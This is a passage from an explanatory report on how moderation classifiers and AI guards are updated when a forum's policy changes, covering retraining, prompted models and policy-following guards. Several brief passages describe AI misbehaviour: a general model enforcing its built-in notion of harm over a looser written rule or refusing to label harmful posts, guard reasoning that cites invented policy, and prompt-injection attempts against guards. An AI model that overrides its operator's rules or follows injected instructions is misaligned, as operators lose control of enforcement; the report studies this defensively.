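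A classifier trained on many labels can average out scattered mistakes, such as those a tired annotator makes. This may be why some distilled classifiers do better than the models that labeled their training data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports on a 2025 project that combined the votes of several language models into 48,330 labels for media bias. The resulting classifiers beat those models by 5 to 9 percent on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement with the true labels. But when a language model misreads a rule, it repeats the mistake on every similar post. GPT-5.2, for example, marked far more comments about border control as hostile than people did, a gap of 49 percentage points. Training on more labels from the same model would only reinforce this error. On the forum, a labeling model might similarly treat any mention of milligrams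 as advice.

Such errors are also harder to catch. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2 to 14 percent of their mistakes with a confidence above 0.90, compared with 11 to 30 percent for those trained on the full set from GPT-5.2. An operator who sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers will therefore see fewer of the guard's mistakes.

A large model can also write the posts themselves, which is an option when a rule is so new that hardly anyone has broken it. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared synthetic examples with human-labeled ones in several languages. Up to about 100 examples, classifiers trained on either kind performed about equally well. Beyond that, more human-labeled examples kept improving the classifiers, while more synthetic ones added little. At 400 examples, the gap reached 5 percent in widely used languages and 10 percent in others. Training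 on human-labeled examples also failed less often. Synthetic posts can get a guard started on the dosage rule, but the forum should replace them with real ones as users post them.

Using model labels also removes most of the work of correcting old data. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model write a second wording of each policy, labeled the same posts under both wordings, and reviewed by hand only those where the labels differed. When they altered a policy significantly, they could repeat the procedure without having people relabel the whole dataset. However, the procedure misses posts that get the same wrong label under both wordings, since no one reviews them. The operator also has to record which policy each label belongs to. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends numbering the versions of policies and prompts and periodically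 relabeling old items under the current version. It also recommends keeping the same version of the labeling model where possible, because a provider's update can change the labels even if the policy hasn't changed.

### Damage to the rules that did not change

The cheapest way to retrain is to continue training the existing guard on the new examples alone. It is also the riskiest, because a model that learns a new task can get worse at the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the forum's retrained guard catches 90 percent of dosage advice, but its recall on drug sales drops from 90 to 80 percent. It now catches 20,500 of 25,000 violations, so overall recall has risen from 72 to 82 percent even though 2,000 more drug sales get through every day. The forum would detect this loss only by measuring recall separately for each category.

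The standard remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old categories into the new training data. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025) applies replay to classifiers that detect deviant behavior online, and adds altered copies of the old examples to the stored set. Very little old data can also help with a related problem, in which chatbots lose their safety training when someone fine-tunes them on harmless data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) report in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* that adding well-chosen safety examples equal to 0.05 percent of the training data reduced harmful answers by up to 41 percent. It is still unknown whether so little would protect a guard. If the classifier is small, the forum can avoid the problem by retraining from scratch on the full dataset, provided it has corrected the outdated labels.

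Even a guard that forgets nothing will change some verdicts it should have left alone. Two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If each errs on a share e of posts, the share on which they disagree can be anywhere from 0 to 2e. The forum's old guard had an error rate of 0.4 percent, so a replacement with the same rate could reverse up to 8,000 verdicts a day on posts that the policy change doesn't concern. This looks arbitrary to users, because a post that was allowed last week is removed under a rule that hasn't changed. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that the inconsistency can depend on a post's subject and correlates with socio-demographic factors, so it may affect some groups more than others. Overall accuracy doesn't show these reversals, so the forum has to run both guards on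 the same recent posts and read the ones where they differ.

One way to limit such damage is to leave the guard's weights unchanged. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small add-on models, with a few thousand parameters each, to read a guard's internal state and estimate whether its verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. If the verdict is judged more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. To test this on a new rule, they added a clause that forbids an assistant from agreeing to a harmful request, even if it then says nothing harmful. Recall for two guards that had never learned the clause was about 12 points lower on it than on their familiar rules. The add-on brought recall to within 1.8 points of the familiar rules on one dataset, but a gap remained on the other. Depending on the guard and dataset, the add-on also lowered the share of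 harmless items blocked by up to 5.3 points or raised it by up to 7.0.

In a separate test, the researchers injected new kinds of harm into the traffic, and updating the add-on was enough in 79 of 100 cases. They treated fine-tuning as a last resort because it could make the guard worse elsewhere. The method still needs labeled examples, which GPT-5-Nano supplied. It also needs access to the guard's internals, so operators can't use it on guards they can only reach through a provider's service.

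### How serious the cost still is

The traditional reason to avoid retraining, the need to pay people for thousands of new labels, mostly no longer applies. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, GPT-5.2 could label 100,000 forum posts for about $110. Their comments had a median length of 14 words, so longer posts and a long policy in every prompt would cost more, though probably still less than a week of an expert's time. With a few hundred dollars for compute, the forum could have a retrained guard in days. Developers still try to avoid retraining, however. *Case as Judge*, published in November 2026, presents a moderation system that adapts to a new policy only through changes to a library of past cases, with all model weights fixed.

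Those steps produce only a candidate classifier. People still have to decide what the dosage rule means and label a test set, as they would after editing a prompt. This human work probably explains why Meta's description of its own labeling at the end of 2025 did not match the one-day update that Mozes and colleagues foresaw in 2023. Only retraining requires relabeling, a training run and a check for worse performance on the unchanged rules. This is a modest amount of work for a forum that revises its policy twice a year, but a platform that amends dozens of rules a year would be doing it almost continuously.

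Retraining remains expensive when language models misapply the new rule, because the forum must again collect expert labels and wait months. When the models apply the rule well, the forum could use one as the guard without any retraining, unless running it on a million posts a day costs too much or takes too long.

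## Giving the policy to a general model as a prompt

For every post, the forum sends the model three pieces of text: an instruction, the policy and the post itself. As with Shieldstral, the guard's score is the probability that the model gives to one particular next word, the one that stands for a violation. If the instruction asks for Yes or No, and Yes means that the post breaks the policy, the score is

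s = P(Yes | instruction, policy, post).

The raw probability needs a small correction, because a model may put part of its probability on "yes" or "YES" and part on words that don't answer the question. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's guard, adds up the probabilities of the likely spellings of each answer before comparing the totals. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.48, "yes" 0.12 and "No" 0.20. The total for yes is 0.60, so the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Operators can do the same with a general model if the company hosting it reveals the probabilities.

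A single word can change such scores more than it should. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that many guards confidently rated a blank message safe, and many confidently flagged a message containing only the word "unsafe". Guards in the Llama Guard family were also more likely to flag a chatbot's reply after an unsafe question, even when the reply was blank. These are specialized guards, but a general model's score comes from the same kind of next-word probabilities and deserves the same caution.

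OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) is an early account of the practice. Policy experts labeled a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labeled the same set from the written policy without seeing their answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasons and clarified the policy if it was ambiguous. They repeated the cycle until they were satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. For large volumes, it suggested distilling GPT-4 into a much smaller model by training that model on GPT-4's labels.

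### The forum's new rule as a prompt

Here is how version 2 of the forum's drug policy, with the ban on dosage advice, might look in full.

```
TASK
Decide whether the post at the end breaks the forum's drug policy.
Apply only the rules below. Answer Yes if it breaks them, No if not.

DEFINITIONS
Drug: an illegal drug, or a prescription medicine used without a
prescription.
Dosage advice: any recommendation of how much of a drug to take, or
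how often.

Content breaks the policy if it offers or asks to buy, sell or trade a drug, puts a buyer in touch with a seller, or gives dosage advice in plain words or slang, with or without numbers.

DOES NOT BREAK THE POLICY
- Warning that an amount is dangerous or deadly.
- Describing past use or recovery without recommending an amount.
- Advice on medicines sold without a prescription.
- News and debate about drugs and drug law.

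EXAMPLES
"First time on mushrooms? Take half of what your friends take." Yes
"Two of those pills put my brother in hospital." No
"I was on 40 mg a day. Clean since March." No
"Two paracetamol every six hours is fine for most adults." No
"Anyone near Leeds selling? I can pay tonight." Yes

POST
(the text of the post)
```

The layout follows the one Chakrabarti and colleagues used for their training policies: a definition, what violates the policy, what doesn't, and borderline examples. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, a guide to using Zentropi's guard in an open-source moderation tool, also recommends a section on how to interpret ambiguous language. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of notes on prompting OpenAI's guard, suggests four to six short examples and warns against words like "generally" and "usually", which make it unclear when the rule applies. Examples help most with cases a model is likely to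 get wrong. Here, one violation contains no number and one harmless post mentions milligrams, so a model that flagged posts only for mentioning quantities would get both wrong.

The new lines can be typed in minutes, but deciding what they should say takes longer because the forum has to answer the same questions about nurses and overdose warnings that it would face when writing a labeling guide.

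The prompt is still flawed because it covers prescription medicines "used without a prescription", and a post rarely shows whether its readers have one. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept such criteria out of their policies, along with any that depended on an author's intentions or on whether a claim was true. They wanted independent readers to apply the rules consistently, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between readers. "Prohibit offensive content about protected groups" fails that test because people disagree about what is offensive. A ban on calls for violence that defines violence and lists the groups is far more likely to pass. The forum could fix its rule by naming the medicines it covers.

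Chakrabarti and colleagues used the two-wording check to avoid relabeling whole datasets, but it can also find the remaining ambiguities in a policy. Where the two sets of labels differed, they looked for the phrase responsible and revised it, repeating this until the sets agreed with an F1 above 0.9. The check needs no human labels at the start.

Many small communities have no professional policy writers, and OpenAI observes that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. It has released a set of policies on risks to teenagers, written as prompts, for others to adapt. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) automates drafting with a language model that takes a short description of the domain, searches the web, extracts rules and groups them into a policy document. Across five kinds of harm, two small models moderated better with these drafts than with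 a bare definition or a handful of examples. In several domains, the drafts came close to sections written by experts. But a draft compiled from the web reflects what other platforms forbid, so a community still has to decide whether it agrees with those rules.

### One call or several

The drug policy may be one of twenty that the forum enforces. Putting them all in one prompt requires only one call per post. Checking each policy separately keeps the prompts short, shows which rule a post broke, and prevents an edit to the drug rule from changing the verdicts on spam. But separate checks also give the model more chances to flag a harmless post. If each check wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless posts, and the errors are independent, nine checks together will flag 37 percent of them.

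*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) compared the two arrangements on nine policies for a company's AI system and 225 requests from its users. Each request broke one policy or none, and a model was right only if it approved a harmless request or named the policy that a harmful request broke. In a third arrangement, the model first listed the steps needed to fulfill the request, then judged whether those steps were associated with the action the policy forbids.

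| Model | All nine policies in one prompt | One policy per call | One policy per call, question reframed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.1% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 26.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 13.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B flagged every harmless request when asked about one policy at a time. All of these results are poor. About 53 percent of the requests were harmless, so a guard that approved everything would have matched or beaten every entry in the table except gpt-oss-120b's 55.1 percent. However, the harmless requests were deliberately hard, with wording close to that of the policies, and stronger models now exist. The differences between columns are still informative, because the best arrangement for one model was among the worst for another. Large models also struggle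 with long combined prompts. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that GPT-5-thinking, given several policies in one prompt, judged all of them correctly in 43.2 percent of cases. The forum should try both arrangements on its own test posts and repeat the comparison when it changes models.

### Adding examples to the policy

The five examples in the forum's prompt are the same for every post. A system can also look up past decisions on similar posts and add them to the prompt. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu about hostility between men and women. Moderators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A general model's average recall across the four levels rose from 50 percent with only the policy in the prompt to 65 percent with similar past cases added.

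The researchers then revised the policy, which flipped the labels of 20 percent of the posts, but left the old labels on the retrieved cases. Recall was now 46 percent without cases and 54 percent with them. The outdated cases still helped, but only about half as much as before. A forum that adds an exception to its drug policy should therefore also review its examples, since the prompt doesn't show which one the forum means when an old example contradicts the new rule.

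Lu and colleagues' own system relies only on precedents, not on written clauses. It compares each new post with a library of 40,000 past cases and decides by a vote among up to 16 of the closest, provided they are similar enough. After the policy revision, its average recall fell only from 84 to 83 percent. The small drop is less surprising given that its library received the new labels, while the cases in the comparison prompt kept the old ones. If the label changes were spread evenly across the cases, someone had to relabel about 8,000 of those in the library.

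### Reasoning and retrieved clauses

Whether to have the model reason before its verdict depends partly on the model. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) compared plain prompts with prompts that asked for reasoning on eight safety benchmarks. Llama-3-70B's average F1 was 0.43 with the plain prompt and 0.84 with the reasoning prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, which reasons without being asked, the two scores were nearly the same, at 0.81 and 0.82. The prompts came from different earlier studies and may have differed in other ways, so reasoning may not account for all of Llama's gain. Reasoning also takes longer and makes the decision threshold less useful, as it did on Meta's tasks.

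CourtGuard itself is designed for policies too long to send with every post. It works as follows.

1. The system splits the policy documents into overlapping passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the text under review.
2. One copy of the model argues from these passages that the text is a violation, and another argues that it isn't. By default they go two rounds.
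3. A third copy, the judge, scores the regulatory threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

On the eight benchmarks, CourtGuard with gpt-oss-20b had an average accuracy of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.86. WildGuard, a fixed-taxonomy guard, had 0.86 and 0.84, and a vote among several copies of gpt-oss-20b without any policy text had 0.86 and 0.83. CourtGuard's scores were only slightly higher, although its debate needs five model calls, compared with one for a plain prompt.

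Most of the gain seems to come from supplying more policy text. On JailJudge, a benchmark of attacks on chatbots, accuracy rose from 81.7 percent without retrieval to 84.0 percent with retrieval from one safety policy and 88.7 percent with two. Cutting the debate to one round gave 89.3 percent.

To test a change of policy, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced CourtGuard's safety rules with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and ran it on 100 edits. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each judged 90 percent correctly, and the general gpt-oss-20b judged 86 percent correctly. That difference of four edits could easily be chance. All three could immediately apply a policy far from the usual harm categories fairly well.

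This design could cause two problems for an operator with unusual rules. Retrieval may find the clause that forbids something but miss the exception three pages later, so the model would apply a stricter policy than the written one. The default scoring also gives half the weight to practical harm, which the operator's policy may not mention. An explanation of how to cheat in a video game clearly breaks the rule on the gamers' forum but threatens nobody, so it would score 3 + 1 = 4, or "borderline". For a policy as short as the forum's drug rules, sending the whole text every time is simpler.

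### Five challenges, and evidence on format

Palla and colleagues describe five challenges for platforms that move their policies into prompts. A policy written for people has to be rewritten so that a model applies it as intended. Changes in layout or phrasing can alter the model's verdicts even when they don't alter the policy's meaning. Policy writers now have to understand how models behave, and engineers who adjust a prompt are in effect writing policy. When a verdict is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the error came from the policy text, the model's interpretation of it, or the interaction between them.

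The remaining challenge is what the paper calls technological determinism, in which platforms may drift toward rules that models can easily apply and give up those that need judgment. The fix suggested above for the forum's prompt is a small example, since a list of named medicines is easier to apply than "used without a prescription" but forbids something slightly different.

Palla and colleagues measured the effect of a policy's format by having GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 requests for music playlists into categories such as hate and self-harm. A streaming platform's moderators had helped label the requests. The model received the same policies in several styles, and its accuracy was highest with bullet points and sections and lowest with long-winded prose. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had nearly identical averages, 0.7890 and 0.7897, but the results differed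 from category to category, and the model gave different verdicts on the same requests. An operator who compared only the averages would have missed these differences.

In a further test, the researchers added facts and examples to the policies step by step, and accuracy rose on average, though unevenly across categories. Together, the two results suggest that a longer prompt helps when the extra words add information about the rule and hurts otherwise. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several formats before choosing one, keeping a collection of hard cases, and recording every change to the prompt with the reason for it.

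### How prompted models go wrong

Many communities have rules like "be respectful", which members learn to interpret by watching what the moderators remove. A model given only the text of the rule lacks those examples. Neumann, Turk and Wyss (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that putting the rules in a prompt can't fully determine how a model applies them. Where a rule is vague, the model relies on what it learned about respect in training, so its verdicts may look reasonable while enforcing a standard other than the community's.

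A general model's built-in notion of harm can also override a rule that is clear but looser or more unusual than most. A harm-reduction forum that allows dosage advice because it prevents overdoses would be a hard case. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined posts containing three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. It compared four general models with four moderation systems, using labels from community members. Only the systems that took their policy from the prompt responded to changes in it, and explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. So an explanation that cites the right clause is weak evidence that the clause determined the verdict.

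The same prompted model can be too lenient on one rule and too strict on another. When Chakrabarti and colleagues gave GPT-4o their policies on harassment, all of its flags were correct, but it caught only 17 percent of the violations. On toxicity it caught 89 percent, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the team was comparing it with their own product.

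*Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes prompts that an operator could copy to check for this problem. One has the model moderate without a policy, one limits removal to content that explicitly dehumanizes people, and one requires removal of anything offensive and of anything in doubt. If the model decides to remove a crude but permitted joke under all three, its training has probably outweighed the permissive policy.

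A general model may also decline to answer a prompt that contains a harmful post, because its developer trained it to refuse harmful material. The score formula can hide a refusal. Suppose the model puts 97 percent of its probability on the opening words of a refusal, 2 percent on Yes and 1 percent on No. The corrected score is 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67, which looks like a moderately confident verdict, so the operator also has to check the total probability of Yes and No. Refusals are probably most common on the worst posts, so software that treats every answer other than Yes as permission would let through the content the forum most wants to stop.

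When the company hosting the model updates it, verdicts can change even if the forum hasn't changed its policy. To avoid this, the forum can request a fixed version for as long as the provider offers one, or run a model whose weights it has downloaded. Otherwise, it should rerun its test posts after every update and read the ones whose verdicts changed.

Finally, a post sits in the same prompt as the policy, and its author may use it to give the guard instructions.

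### Letting a model edit the policy

In OpenAI's 2023 procedure, people rewrote the policy after looking at the mistakes. Newer tools use a model for this step too. An optimizer tries the current policy on labeled posts, has a model propose new wording based on the errors, tests that wording against the labels, and keeps the version that scores best.

*Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) describes such a tool, which Zentropi built for its own guards. When the tool edited only the policy, it raised F1 by an average of 8.4 percent across policies that Zentropi considered mature. Another mode alternates between correcting the labels to fit the policy and editing the policy to fit the labels, until neither improves. Zentropi reports a gain of 11.2 percent for this mode, measured against the corrected labels. That score rises whether the tool fixes a labeler's mistake or changes a correct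 label to match the guard's error. The 8.4 percent figure is therefore more reliable, though Zentropi doesn't mention whether it tested the edited policies on posts that the optimizer hadn't used.

That omission matters because a prompt can overfit just as weights can. If the prompt misses a post about mushrooms, an optimizer may add "flag posts about mushrooms", which fixes that example but will soon flag a harmless recipe. *TextReg* (2026) tries to prevent this by using a model to separate general rules from patches for a single case, then discarding the patches. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), which concerns safety guidelines for chatbots, uses one set of prompts to find errors and a separate set to choose among the rewritten guidelines. According to *Local Edits, Global Ripples* (2026), an edit can also help when tested alone but do damage after other edits have accumulated.

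Small test sets make all this harder to see. *Goldsmith* (2026) optimizes the definitions used in text annotation against 15 examples with known answers. On one task, the original definition and its first rewrite each got 8 right. That score is compatible with a true accuracy from about 30 to 75 percent, so a sizable improvement or decline could go unnoticed.

Optimizing a prompt takes a modest amount of computing. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that GEPA, a widely used optimizer, consumed about 6.5 million tokens per task on average, on general problems unrelated to moderation. By comparison, the forum's guard would process 300 million tokens on an ordinary day, counting only the prompts at roughly 300 tokens each.

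Like training, prompt optimization uses labeled examples, a measure of error, repeated adjustment, and held-out data to catch overfitting. The prompt-tuning that Mozes and colleagues proposed in 2023 even adjusts numbers that take the place of a policy's words. But when the optimized prompt is written in words, people can read it, compare it with the previous version and undo a bad edit in seconds. They can also see when the optimizer has changed the policy itself. If the forum's moderators have been ignoring dosage advice about caffeine pills, an optimizer may add an exemption for such advice, and the forum can then decide whether to keep it. A retrained classifier would learn to ignore those posts without writing down an exemption for the forum to review.

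Optimizing a prompt is like retraining in that both need up-to-date labels. When the forum amends its rules, it has to correct the labels before it optimizes again, or the optimizer will push the new prompt back toward the old rules. A forum that writes its prompt by hand and checks it against a few hundred fresh labels can still have a new rule in force within days. But if it relies on heavy optimization for accuracy, it has to repeat that work after every amendment and loses some of the speed that made the prompt attractive.

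## Using a small guard trained to follow any written policy

With a prompted general model, the forum can change its drug policy quickly, but the model may apply a built-in notion of harm instead of the written policy, and it may be too slow or expensive for a million posts a day. Policy-following guards are meant to solve both problems. The developer trains a smaller model once, on many different policies, so that it learns to apply whatever policy it receives.

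### Why ordinary training teaches one policy

Adding the policy text to the training data isn't enough to make a guard use it. If the developer of an ordinary guard put the same policy in front of every training example, the text would not help the model distinguish violations from other posts. The model would learn to predict the labels from the posts alone, and training would not have taught it to change its verdicts when an operator later changed the policy.

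Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their guard, CoPE, on data that rules out this shortcut. The same post appears under several policies with conflicting labels, so nobody could predict the label from the post alone. They call this contradictory example training. With three versions of a drug policy, the data might look like this:

| Post | Only sales banned | Sales and dosage advice banned | Any mention of drugs banned |
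|---|---|---|---|
| "Selling ten pills, message me." | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| "First time on mushrooms? Take half of what your friends take." | Allowed | Violation | Violation |
| "I was on 40 mg a day. Clean since March." | Allowed | Allowed | Violation |
| "My tomatoes are finally ripe." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A guard that ignored the policy could get at most 10 of these 12 labels right, by always flagging the mushroom advice and never flagging the recovery story. A guard has to use the policy text to get all 12 right.

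More generally, let q be the share of the training policies that forbid a given post. A guard that ignores the policy can label that post correctly at most

max(q, 1 − q)

of the time. With a single policy, q is always 0 or 1, so ignoring the text costs nothing. At q = 0.5, ignoring the text is no better than tossing a coin. Posts that every policy forbids, or every policy allows, therefore teach the guard nothing about reading. The useful posts lie in between, and Chakrabarti and colleagues chose areas of harm in which they could find content ranging from mild to extreme.

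The training policies have to be clear, but they don't have to be sensible. A policy that allows death threats is as useful as one that forbids them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar method to images.

### Turning one policy into twenty-five

CoPE's training data covers hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, which the team defined as incivility toward others in the conversation. The team wrote a seed policy of moderate strictness for each area. Moderate policies tend to contain many prohibitions and many exceptions, so they can be made stricter or looser in many ways.

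The team then made four variants of each seed, from very permissive to very strict. They loosened a policy by removing or narrowing its prohibitions and adding exceptions, and tightened it by doing the reverse. They also worded each variant differently, even for ideas it shared with the seed.

For some areas, they also made three to five small variants of each of the five policies. Each variant left out a particular subcategory or definition. For example, a variant of a hate speech policy might omit one protected group and keep the rest of the wording the same. This produced 15 to 25 policies from one seed, all applied to the same posts.

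The strictness variants and the small variants probably teach different things. A guard trained only on the strictness variants could learn to judge a policy's tone and flag more posts when the text sounds severe. Deleting one protected group barely changes the tone, but it flips the labels of posts that attack only that group. A guard has to notice the missing words to label those posts correctly. Most real amendments are also this small. Chakrabarti and colleagues didn't train a guard without the small variants, so nobody knows how much those variants contribute.

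Finally, the team assembled triplets of policy text, post and label, and used them to train a small set of additional weights for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The trained model reads a policy and a post and outputs a single character, 0 or 1.

### Where CoPE's labels came from

The labels came from the two-wording check, which the team ran in rounds for each policy. Claude 3 Opus, a general model from Anthropic, reworded the team's draft policy, and a person tidied up the result. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labeled a collection of posts under both wordings. Where the labels differed, people kept the one that better fitted the original policy and clarified the policy before the next round.

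The loop ended when the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. If each wording flags 100 posts out of 1,000, an F1 of 0.9 means that 90 posts appear on both lists and 10 are unique to each, so people have to review 20 posts instead of 1,000. For the strictness variants, the team kept the machine's rewording as the final policy, which is why the phrasing varies so much.

GPT-4 produced the other 980 labels in this example, and no human reviewed them. CoPE was therefore trained partly to reproduce how GPT-4 applies policies, including its mistakes. CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on policies held back from training, but the team produced most of the reference labels for that comparison the same way.

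The method also works only with policies clear enough for independent readers to agree on. Clarity makes the labels consistent, but it also affects what the guard learns. When a policy is vague, whoever labels the posts fills the gaps with general ideas about what is offensive, and a guard trained on those labels learns to rely on the same ideas. Contradictory examples are supposed to prevent this habit. Training on a rule like "be respectful" would therefore undo some of their effect, and there is little reason to expect CoPE to apply such a rule well afterwards. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that requiring clear policies may be useful in itself because it forces a platform to spell out its criteria.

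### Reasoning from the policy before answering

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. OpenAI made the guard in two sizes by further training its open general models, gpt-oss. According to OpenAI, the larger has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. Operators can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

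The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal guard. OpenAI trained it by giving it a policy and an item to label, then rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a verdict, and that such reasoning helps models like this apply newly written policies.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of this ability in which each model received several policies at once and judged the same item under all of them. An item counted as correct only if every judgment was right.

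| Model | Items with every policy judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without guard training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without guard training | 32.1% |

Training the models as guards improved scores far more than increasing their size. It added 13.8 points to the larger model's score and 11.5 to the smaller model's, while without that training the larger model beat the smaller one by only 0.4 points. The trained 20b model scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model.

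Like GPT-5.5's exact-match scores, these figures look low partly because a single mistake makes the whole item count as wrong. If a model's errors are independent, the rise from 32.5 to 46.3 percent means it makes about 31 percent fewer mistakes per policy, almost regardless of how many policies it received.

The advantage was smaller when the models had fewer rules to tell apart. On a public moderation dataset from 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 of 82.9 percent, compared with 80.4 for gpt-oss-120b without the guard training and 79.8 for gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, with a short handwritten policy, it scored 79.3, above gpt-oss-120b's 76.7 but below gpt-5-thinking's 81.0. The multi-policy test was internal to OpenAI, which may have favored models trained on the judgments of OpenAI's experts.

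OpenAI didn't directly train the guard's written reasoning, and warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the guard was asked to apply. A moderator who uses the reasoning to answer an appeal should check that any clause it cites is in the policy.

Guard training may also have made the models easier to manipulate. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tries to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger guard resisted in 72.8 percent of cases, compared with 78.0 percent for gpt-oss-120b. For the smaller pair, the figures were 51.2 and 63.9 percent. OpenAI doesn't know the cause. It ran these tests in a chat setting, which the guards aren't intended for, but posts on the forum can also contain attempts to override the model's instructions.

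### Evidence that varied policies do the teaching

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained to follow written policies with the same model given ordinary safety training, a comparison that neither CoPE nor gpt-oss-safeguard provides. The guard was designed for company chatbots, where the important rules are often about business. Air Canada, for example, had to pay refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, and no standard list of harms covers offering a refund.

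They began with about 500 handwritten rules, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand these to 5,000. They then combined and rephrased the rules to make 40,000 policies, typically of three or four rules each. Language models wrote conversations in which a chatbot followed or broke its policy, producing 61,500 training examples.

GPT-4o labeled these conversations one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. A conversation failed if it broke any rule in its policy. DynaGuard was trained on the harder task of judging the whole policy at once. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6 percent of the labels in a sample weighted toward difficult cases.

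The main models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from ordinary safety datasets. They then went through reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples, using comparisons of several answers to the same input, as in Meta's experiments. The test, DynaBench, has 543 conversations built around rules that don't occur in the training data. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard had an F1 of 73.1 percent, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3, which received the rules as a custom category.

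Hoover and colleagues compared training data using Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters. WildGuard here refers to a test of ordinary harms.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary safety examples | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each, same total | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, with 40,000 more examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

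Ordinary safety training nearly doubled the score on ordinary harms but hardly helped with new rules. Training on varied policies raised the score on new rules by almost 50 points. It also helped with ordinary harms, even though its training examples contained no standard safety categories. Some of the gain on DynaBench may come from familiarity with its style, since language models helped write the conversations in both the training set and the test. Even so, the second and third rows are the clearest evidence that models learn to read policies from a variety of policies, not from more examples of harm.

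Written reasoning contributed less. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter guard's F1 on DynaBench fell only from 73.1 to 72.5. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-4B, training on labels alone gave an F1 of 75.9, about the same as training that also included reasoning and reinforcement learning. But the extra training raised F1 on ordinary harms from 53.2 to 68.0.

DynaGuard had more trouble with complicated rules than with unfamiliar subjects. It was wrong in 60.7 percent of the cases designed around rules with several clauses, 53.4 percent of those where the rule required counting, and 73.4 percent of those where it depended on factual knowledge. Its error rate on industry-specific rules was only 1.4 percent. The forum's ban on dosage advice has four exceptions, so it is closer to the rules with several clauses, which DynaGuard often got wrong.

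Hoover and colleagues also designed each DynaBench conversation for one policy and didn't systematically reuse it with contradictory policies. A good score on DynaBench therefore doesn't show that DynaGuard would reverse a verdict if someone deleted the rule behind it.

### Editing the policy, the behavior or neither

Feng and colleagues built such reversals into the data for AdaGuard, a guard that judges software agents. These agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. The researchers took records of agents' actions and edited them in three ways.

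A policy change alters a permission, condition, threshold or exception while the record stays the same. For example, an agent that emails a report to a customer might comply with one policy but break another that requires approval first.

The facts about the agent's behavior can change while the policy stays the same. For example, the agent may now have approval, or the email may fail to send. If the email fails, the agent has broken a rule against trying to send the report, but not a rule against sending it.

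Some policy changes shouldn't matter. Reordering the rules, relabeling them, or adding rules that the agent didn't break leaves the meaning of the correct answer unchanged.

Together these edits train the guard directly for steerability. The dataset has only 10,939 training examples, but its policies range from one rule to a hundred. AdaGuard must write a short analysis and then list every rule that the agent broke.

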